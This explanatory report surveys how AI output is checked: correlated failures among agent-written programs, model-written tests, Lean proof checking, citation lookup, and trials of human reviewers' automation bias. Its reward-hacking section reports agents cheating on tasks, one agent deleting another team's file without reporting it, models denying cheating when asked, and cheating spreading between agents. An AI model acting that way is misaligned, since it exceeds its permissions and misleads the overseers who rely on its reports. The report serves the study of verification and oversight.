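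Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that critics had misdescribed their work, which tested a single hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. The original paper concluded that a redundant system may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that redundancy is useless. It added that more versions might make up for the difference.

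### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software largely on their own, can produce as many versions as anyone wants without the expense of hiring 27 programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents from five products, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests.

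On a million random inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language or the agent did not prevent these shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages that Ron and colleagues could compare, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

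Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle also contains them, so these programs could report that the points did not fit when they did.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote. A group failed on an input if at least two of its members did.

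| On a million inputs | One program | Majority of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of failures | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Failures in the worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting helped because the programs' failures, though dependent, were not identical. A majority vote among three programs removes any fault that only one of them has, and much of the average failure rate came from such a fault. The worst program accounts for 218 of the 387 failures, and almost any two other programs would outvote it.

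Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and the totals fit the assumption that all 18 fail on the same 419 inputs. That fault would add 157 failures to the average for single programs. A random group of three would include at least two of the 18 programs 31% of the time, which gives an average of 131 failures, the same as the measured figure. On this assumption, voting removed nearly all of the isolated failures but only about a sixth of the shared ones. Groups of five would still contain a faulty majority 27% of the time.

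The experiment covers one small program, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one version of it. Another run might give different totals, especially if it did not produce the one very bad version.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covered a wider range of tasks, using contest problems that each had a precise specification and a single correct behaviour. The researchers first discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. Of the pairs of faulty programs that remained, 65.9% failed on the same ordinary inputs significantly more often than chance would explain. On inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted number, the share rose to 71.8%.

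A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, a majority vote of three programs 90%, and a majority vote of five 91%. Voting produced about 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figure was 24% to 27%. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and mixing styles of instruction barely helped.

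No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was fully correct 98% of the time on its own, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. These percentages exclude programs that failed the basic tests, so they overstate how often the models would succeed on a new problem.

The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs and found that different failures can have the same cause. In one problem, programs had to determine whether equal values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored where the values were. Someone comparing only the test results would have thought these programs more diverse than they were.

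### When every checker reads the same specification

In each of these experiments, all the programs came from one written specification, so it is an obvious possible cause of the faults they shared. Knight and Leveson rejected that explanation for their experiment. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier project exposed ambiguities in it, and in their opinion none of the common faults came from unclear wording.

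Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own analysis only partly supports this. Whether three points fit inside a circle has one right answer, and the programs calculated it wrongly. The specification was ambiguous about two other conditions, which compare angles. A program could measure the angle on either side, and because the comparison allows a small tolerance, the two methods sometimes give different answers. The programs for the contest problems shared faults even though those problems had precise specifications, so a clear specification is not enough to make failures independent.

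An unclear or mistaken specification can cause failures that voting may not prevent. If a requirement has two readings, the programs may split between them, and their disagreement can alert someone to the problem. But if every model produces code for the same wrong reading, or the specification clearly requires the wrong thing, the programs that follow it will agree. A program that implements the specification carelessly is then the most likely to disagree, and it will be outvoted.

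Likewise, adding more checkers that only read or judge the output does not improve validation unless at least one has another source of information about what the user needs.

One remedy is to write the specification twice. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues prepared two independent specifications in a formal language and compared them mathematically to find and repair errors before programming began. In another project, programmers worked from specifications in three different languages, but the same person had written all three. Knight and Leveson called that independence "syntactic only". Asking a model to rephrase a prompt before passing it to a second model has the same weakness, since the new wording can omit whatever the original omitted. A checker who asks the intended user what the output is for may find the omission.

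## Measurements of checks that run a procedure: tests, proof checkers and source lookup

A panel of models can share a mistake because every member reads the output and judges it. Confident or polished writing does not help an output pass a mechanical check, but the check still depends on what it compares the output with, such as the expected result of a test or the formal statement of a theorem.

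### When one model writes both the code and its tests

A test compares what a program returns with an expected result, so the producer's explanation of its code plays no part in the verdict.

A faulty program can pass its tests because no test tries an input on which it fails or because a test expects the wrong result, as happened with `StringUtils.equals`. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the generated tests that passed on buggy code also passed on the repaired version, so they had missed the bug. The others passed only because of the bug and failed once it was fixed.

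Konstantinou and colleagues looked into why tests expose fewer faults when the model has seen the faulty code. Thoroughness is usually measured by line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Coverage was about the same with or without the code, at about 97% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Haiku saw the code and had to question and revise its own tests, it wrote 7,789 of them, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but detected 7.6 percentage points fewer faults.

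The tests' expected results are the likely cause. Tests written from the description alone exposed more faults than the other tests, although they often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently. A test whose expected result is the faulty one can't expose the fault, even if it reaches it. A model that could see the code seems to have relied mostly on it, since adding the task description raised detection by only 1.9 points. On a set of basic Python problems, even deliberately vague descriptions led to better tests than the description and the code together, by 11 to 14 points.

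Having the model summarise the code before writing tests did not solve the problem, although Zhao and colleagues repaired the `StringUtils.equals` test with a description the model had derived from the code. When a model describes a faulty function, it may correct the fault in its description or present it as intended. A description from the person who asked for the program avoids that risk.

Even the tests written from the description alone missed three-quarters of the faults. The miss rate is probably lower for ordinary code, because Konstantinou and colleagues excluded programs that failed more than half of the existing tests and kept the hardest remaining fault for each task. They also used mostly small or cheap models. In both conditions, though, the model that had misunderstood the task also wrote the tests, and hiding the code from it does not correct that misunderstanding.

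Expected results can also come from a customer's worked examples or, when a team is replacing an old program, from running the old and new versions on the same inputs. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) compared model-written tests with existing human-written ones on real bugs in Python programs and found no statistically significant difference in coverage. It cites earlier research by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found that coverage is not strongly correlated with the ability to detect faults. A team choosing between two sets of tests would therefore learn more by running both on programs with known bugs than by comparing their coverage.

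### Code that passes its tests and still gets rejected

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The projects' own developers wrote its tests, so the model being tested has no influence on the expected results. Epoch AI explains that the model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the human repair, and then writes a change to the code. A computer then runs tests that failed before the human repair and should now pass, along with tests that passed before it and should still pass.

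METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked whether the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go in, would accept patches that passed the tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, even after METR adjusted for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were.

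METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below test scores, compared with 35 points before it.

The gap includes failures of both verification and validation. Some patches passed the tests but did not solve the described problem or broke other parts of the program. These patches failed verification, because the description was the specification and the tests covered only part of it. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. They failed validation because the maintainers could not use them, even though they met the stated request.

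The tests rarely rejected valid patches. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. Larger checks of benchmarks have found more such cases. OpenAI warns that tests written for one particular repair can reject other valid repairs, and Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified have some flaw.

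The maintainers in METR's study could not run the project's usual automated checks, and the models could not revise their patches after criticism, as human contributors can. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, so the gap may be smaller now. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing, and none among models that were the best when released.

### How a proof checker reaches a verdict

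Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check it. The author writes the theorem as a formal statement and then writes a proof. Lean turns the proof into elementary steps, and a program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel rejects the proof if any step is invalid.

Because the kernel checks every step, the author's reliability doesn't matter. A valid proof that a model finds after a thousand wrong guesses is as good as one by a careful mathematician. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, traces the design to the computer scientist Robin Milner, who separated the kernel from the rest of the program so that only the kernel could create theorems. Mistakes elsewhere in the program can then prevent a proof from being accepted, but they cannot cause a false theorem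 to be accepted.

A Lean proof counts only if it contains no `sorry`, which lets an author leave a step unproved, and adds no assumptions of its own. Somebody other than the producer should also run the check, which can take a large machine. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the Xena blog's author to look at them. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blogger's own computer ran out of memory, and the blogger declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a 96-core machine.

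The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open question about a procedure on whole numbers, and the Lean kernel accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel lacked a check on one kind of definition. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's code. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have that bug, but it also accepted the proof because Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug.

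Paulson takes the episode as a reason to doubt second checkers. He knows of no case in which one caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura still recommends them, because the false proof had to exploit one bug in Lean and another in nanoda, and nanoda's had already been fixed when somebody reported Lean's. One episode doesn't show how often a second checker helps, but running one has become quick and easy. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, checks Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

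Con-leche also comes with a proof that the mathematics it accepts is free of contradictions, assuming that standard set theory is. Claude models wrote both the kernel and this proof under close human supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked the proof. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs, so Lean's developers had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. If a proof passes both versions, it is unlikely to have passed because of a bug in either language's tools.

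### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The kernel establishes that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the author meant. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless author might state this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That version looks right but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

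Anyone who tried to prove the statement would find that mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is less likely to be noticed, because the proof still succeeds. A successful proof is therefore some evidence that the statement contains no contradiction or silly counterexample, but not that it is as strong as the one announced.

Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Xena describes the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, which is still unproved, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's main library.

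Xena also examined the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38, or 13%, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result of every paper with code would have been wrong about these papers.

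The written proof can also differ from the formal one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish finding a Lean proof of a given theorem from faithfully translating a written argument. An AI system that must produce a proof that Lean accepts may repair or replace a faulty argument. Bastounis and colleagues report that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve.

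The general result is about all possible texts, so it does not rule out a faithful translation of a particular paper. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds despite the mismatch, because the Lean proof does not depend on the paper. The mismatch matters to readers who want to learn the argument or reuse one of its steps, because the computer has not checked the version they are reading.

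### People and computers in the proofs of 2026

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both multiply one number from each row, never using a column twice, and add up the products over every possible choice. They differ only in that the determinant subtracts some of the products instead of adding them. The determinant is quick to compute, but VP ≠ VNP implies that the permanent can't be computed with a comparably small number of additions and multiplications.

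According to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), a Claude model wrote Anthropic's 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's proof followed less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines. When Anthropic released Claude's proof, Lean had checked every step but no human mathematician had. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, points out that a person still had to confirm that the theorem in Lean matched the one in the paper, with no missing condition or altered definition.

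Claude's paper covers every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules of arithmetic. In some of these systems, 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus signs make no difference and the permanent equals the determinant. A theorem stating that the permanent is hard in every field would therefore be false, so the proof has to use another formula for those cases. A reader has to check that the formal definitions handle this correctly, but does not have to follow the tens of thousands of lines of proof.

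An outside committee of five physicists and mathematicians divided the work in the same way when it examined OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported on November 3 that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in Lean matched the standard ones, and they left the computer to check the validity of the proof.

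The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues report that they wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. OpenAI was therefore right about the theorem, but its own formal test was not enough to establish this. In the terms of the IEEE standard, the committee had technical independence because its members formed their own view of what the proof had to establish. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which proof checkers do not test for.

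### Looking up sources

A reference in a report can be wrong because the cited work does not exist, or because the work exists but does not support the claim. A program can check for the first problem by searching a library catalogue or a register of publications for the author, title and year, then comparing the entry with the reference. The result depends on the catalogue, not on whoever produced the reference. Lawyers and consultants have nevertheless submitted invented references to courts and clients. The check can reject a genuine source, since no catalogue is complete.

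Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, checked references that ChatGPT had supplied for short papers on 42 topics. They found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Of the real references, 43% from GPT-3.5 and 24% from GPT-4 contained substantive errors, such as a wrong date. A search for a matching title alone would therefore pass about 82 of every 100 references from GPT-4, and about 20 of those 82 would contain an error that a full comparison with the catalogue should reveal.

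To check whether a source supports a claim, someone has to open the source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. A program can confirm that a quotation appears word for word, but a person has to judge whether a paraphrase is accurate. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check the citations from four AI search engines. On average, about 75% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied, and only about 52% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations. Checking only that each link led to a real page would have missed nearly all the citations that didn't support their sentences.

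A language model can read a source to check whether it supports a claim, but the result is still a model's judgement, though one based on better evidence. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), Kevin Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether sources supported medical statements, and it agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. They then used it to check a version of GPT-4 that could search the web, and found that the sources did not support about 30% of the individual statements. Current models probably invent fewer references than models from 2023 and 2024 did, but a developer who reports only that all the references exist has not measured how many support their claims.

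### When the producer learns to satisfy the check

When a model is trained to satisfy a checker, the errors that remain can be mostly ones the checker misses. Mechanical checks are often used for this training because a computer can run a test suite millions of times and reward every program that passes. Researchers call the result reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

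Anthropic research from August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

The safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which a current AI model, acting as an agent, cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

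| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA. The two Google models have widely different rates, so the developer's name is a poor guide to a particular model's behavior. The rates also depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, so a model with a rate of 4% may cheat more or less often in real use.

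Cheating can include reaching the goal in a way that harms somebody else. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. A check that measured only the free space would have passed this work.

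Asking a model whether it cheated does not replace checking what it did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on computer-security tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked.

When agents work in teams, one agent's cheating can affect the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. After learning that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

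Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% went on to cheat on a different problem with no earlier submissions to copy, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. These results give teams that use many agents a reason to remove rejected work from the shared record. They also mean that attempts by agents that can read each other's submissions are not independent.

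A developer can make a fixed test harder to exploit by hiding part of it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data, and a software team can hold back some tests until the code is finished. Hidden tests stop a model from fitting its program to particular expected results, but they miss whatever the visible tests miss if the same person wrote both from the same idea of the task. Efroni instead built known opportunities to cheat into programming tasks, so that a program can record when a model uses one. This measures cheating without relying on human inspection or model judges, which Efroni considers unreliable, but it covers only the planted opportunities.

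### Outputs with no mechanical check

Many outputs have no expected result, formal statement or catalogue entry to compare them with. A forecast of next year's sales cannot be compared with actual sales until next year. A summary can quote its source accurately and still leave out the most important finding. There is also no such reference for advice on a particular patient's treatment, the strength of a legal argument, the design of a building that has to suit its residents, or the decision about what a specification should require.

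A procedure may still be able to check parts of such outputs. In a consultant's report, a spreadsheet can redo the sums, a program can match the quotations with their sources, and a catalogue search can confirm that the references exist. The recommendation can still be bad even if all of these checks pass, because the consultant's model may have compared the wrong options or ignored a cost that the client cares about. Another model can look for such problems, but it may make some of the same errors as the first, as the earlier experiments showed. Otherwise, the check depends on a person who knows the subject and has time to read the report.

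## Trials of people checking AI output

People are useful as independent checkers because they share no weights with the model and may know things that aren't in the prompt, such as why the client asked for the report. But reviewers usually read the model's answer first, and controlled trials have measured how often they then accept a wrong one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer because the machine gave it, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. Spinellis describes two forms in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*. A reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong suggestion, such as a duplicated routine, and an error of omission by overlooking a problem the machine failed to address, such as a missing test.

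In the clearest measurement in the clinical review, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image had a suggested rating beside it, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
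| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these figures don't predict error rates with a real product.

Reviewers lose some independence when they see the model's answer first. If they work on a case without it, they tend to repeat the model's mistakes only where the case is hard for both. Once they have read the answer, they can also make a mistake because the model made it, so their errors correlate more with the model's. Later evidence may not correct these mistakes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

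### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use and limits of AI, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. The advice was error-free for half of the physicians. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

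The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, and only about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably even larger.

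The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show how well the misled physicians would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that had such a baseline. Correct AI advice made the right decision far more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy to well below the baseline.

People also miss errors in text that is simpler than a diagnosis. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four drafts contained planted errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. Between 13 and 15 of them failed to fix the errors adequately, as epocrates reports, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. All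 but one physician sent at least one message containing an error (quoted in Medical Economics). Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

That amounts to a false acceptance rate of 65% to 75%, close to the 71% that Jin and colleagues measured for models judging their own answers about medical images. The tasks are too different to say which checker is better. But a hospital that relied on physicians who missed errors at this rate would send most faulty drafts to patients.

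### Programmers and researchers who work with AI

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers looked for problems that the researchers had planted in small programs. Some started with a review by GPT-4 and others without one. Both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems.

The second group did poorly, given that the AI reviews they started from already contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If they had kept those and found half of the rest themselves, they would have reached roughly 71%, though this estimate mixes a median with an average. Instead they concentrated on the lines that GPT-4 had commented on. Developers working unaided commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those given an AI review. The AI review didn't save time either. Reviews averaged 56 minutes with it and 42 without, although that difference was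 not statistically significant.

Believing that an AI wrote code may not make people read it more critically. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it labelled as AI-written. The participants looked at the labelled code for up to 60% longer, but their eyes moved over it in the same way, which the researchers took to mean that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure whether the extra time helped participants find faults.

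Reviewers can also run the wrong checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised a coding agent whose work contained defects that caused no visible failure. One task was to add up a member's charges, treating approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently, and the agent handled refunds wrongly. Rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to check its own code would not necessarily reveal the error. The reviewer had to think to test a refund. Participants evaluated risks specific to the task's requirements in only 40 of 71 attempts, and some who saw evidence of a defect did not deal with it. Participants did better in a second round, so practice may help.

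The largest of these experiments tested people and AI as checkers of human work. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science article and look for errors in its code and data. An error counted as major if it could affect the article's conclusions.

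| Average per team | People only | People with ChatGPT | ChatGPT leading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). The experiment does not establish why. It used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the last column is weak evidence of what AI could find today. The middle column may stay relevant longer, because it also reflects how people divide their attention when they have an assistant.

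### Judging before seeing the answer

If reading the AI's answer first causes the trouble, reviewers could write down their own judgement beforehand. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up for diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered using ordinary reference sources, then saw the analysis and could revise.

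Physicians scored 75% on average without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI's analysis first did about 9% better.

This doesn't refute the case for judging first. The AI alone scored 87%, higher than physicians without it, so deferring to it was usually the right choice. Because the researchers had planted no errors in its advice, the trial cannot show which order protects better against a wrong answer. Seeing the AI's analysis after answering mostly helped, but it lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases.

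Everett and colleagues also found that the physicians and the AI influenced each other's answers. In the group that answered first, the physicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI's list then included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. Telling the model to disregard the physician's answer did not always work. Their opinions are independent only if each answers before seeing the other's answer.

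### Warnings, evidence and critiques

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested warning the reviewer instead. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training were given six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for its advice on each case. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

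The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both kinds of warning together, so either could have caused the improvement. The result may also overstate how well the traffic light works, because the researchers had inserted the errors. The three rating models had no particular reason to share those errors, but they might share a mistake that ChatGPT made itself.

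Asking the AI to explain itself is a less dependable remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The review also notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This suggests asking the AI for evidence that makes checking easier, such as the exact passage that supports each claim, rather than an explanation.

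*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a claim-by-claim procedure for checking AI-written notes of medical consultations, mainly with AI as the checker. One model lists the facts in the transcript before any model judges the note, and the procedure then checks the note for each fact. It flagged 24.6% of notes that were missing one fact and 2.7% of complete notes. The best of the simpler AI judges, which assessed the note as a whole, flagged 8.3% and 6.5% respectively. In ten cases where the two methods disagreed, a physician who did not know which verdict came from which method agreed with the fact-by-fact check every time. That is a small sample, and the physician was one of the study's authors. A human reviewer could easily use the same method by listing what a report must contain before opening it.

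AI can also write a critique for the reviewer to read alongside the work. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an experiment in which such critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries, but the developers who started from GPT-4's reviews got no such benefit. Critiques can also make reviewers' judgments more alike, so agreement among reviewers who have all read the same one is weak evidence that they are right. In a very small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had read the same detailed AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

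*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recommends showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own. That way, the reviewer still finds everything they would have found without the AI, and the AI's review can only add to those findings.

In another arrangement, an AI searches for mistakes and people check what it finds. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. Checking a specific claim is much quicker than searching a whole paper for mistakes. But the checker found only 60% of the mistakes planted to test it, and reviewers who look only at what it flags will miss the rest.

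### What people add

Despite these failures, adding a person often improves the result. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical AI system. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, which leaves out any they overlooked. Cardiologists working with AMIE usually caught its fabrications, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall.

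A reviewer doesn't have to be better than the AI at producing answers. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people answered test questions less accurately than the AI did, but did better when they judged the AI's answers. On one set of mathematics questions, a small model was right 46.1% of the time, and the people reviewing its answers were right 53.1% of the time. This result does not show that people could improve on the much stronger models that now exist.

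People may be most useful for catching errors that models tend to miss, and omissions are a promising example. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight designs of AI judge on pairs of notes, one complete and one with an error. When the error was something added or altered, the judges rated the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught few errors, but they caught omissions about as often as false statements. The two studies used different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

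Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found the same weakness in newer systems. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions.

### Planting errors to measure vigilance

A signature or an approval doesn't show how carefully the person read. An organisation can find out as most of these researchers did, by putting known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewer catches. The share of planted errors that the reviewer accepts is their false acceptance rate for that kind of error. Because a reviewer who objects to everything catches every planted error, the organisation must also count false alarms, which Litvak did not do. It also has to remove the planted errors before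 the work goes out.

The result is reliable only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones. The fact-by-fact check on medical notes flagged 24.6% of notes from which the researchers had removed a fact. On real notes from three commercial products, it flagged 52% of those with a confirmed omission, but also 22% of those in which the researchers had found nothing wrong. A reviewer's score on typing errors would be an even worse guide to how well they catch a mistaken assumption. The best source of test errors is probably a record of mistakes that earlier checks missed.

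A trial can count what reviewers do as well as the errors they catch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) put wrong figures into financial summaries and recorded how often the reviewer looked up the original accounts. The reviewer was a Claude model, but a company could keep the same record for its staff.

### When there is more output than reading time

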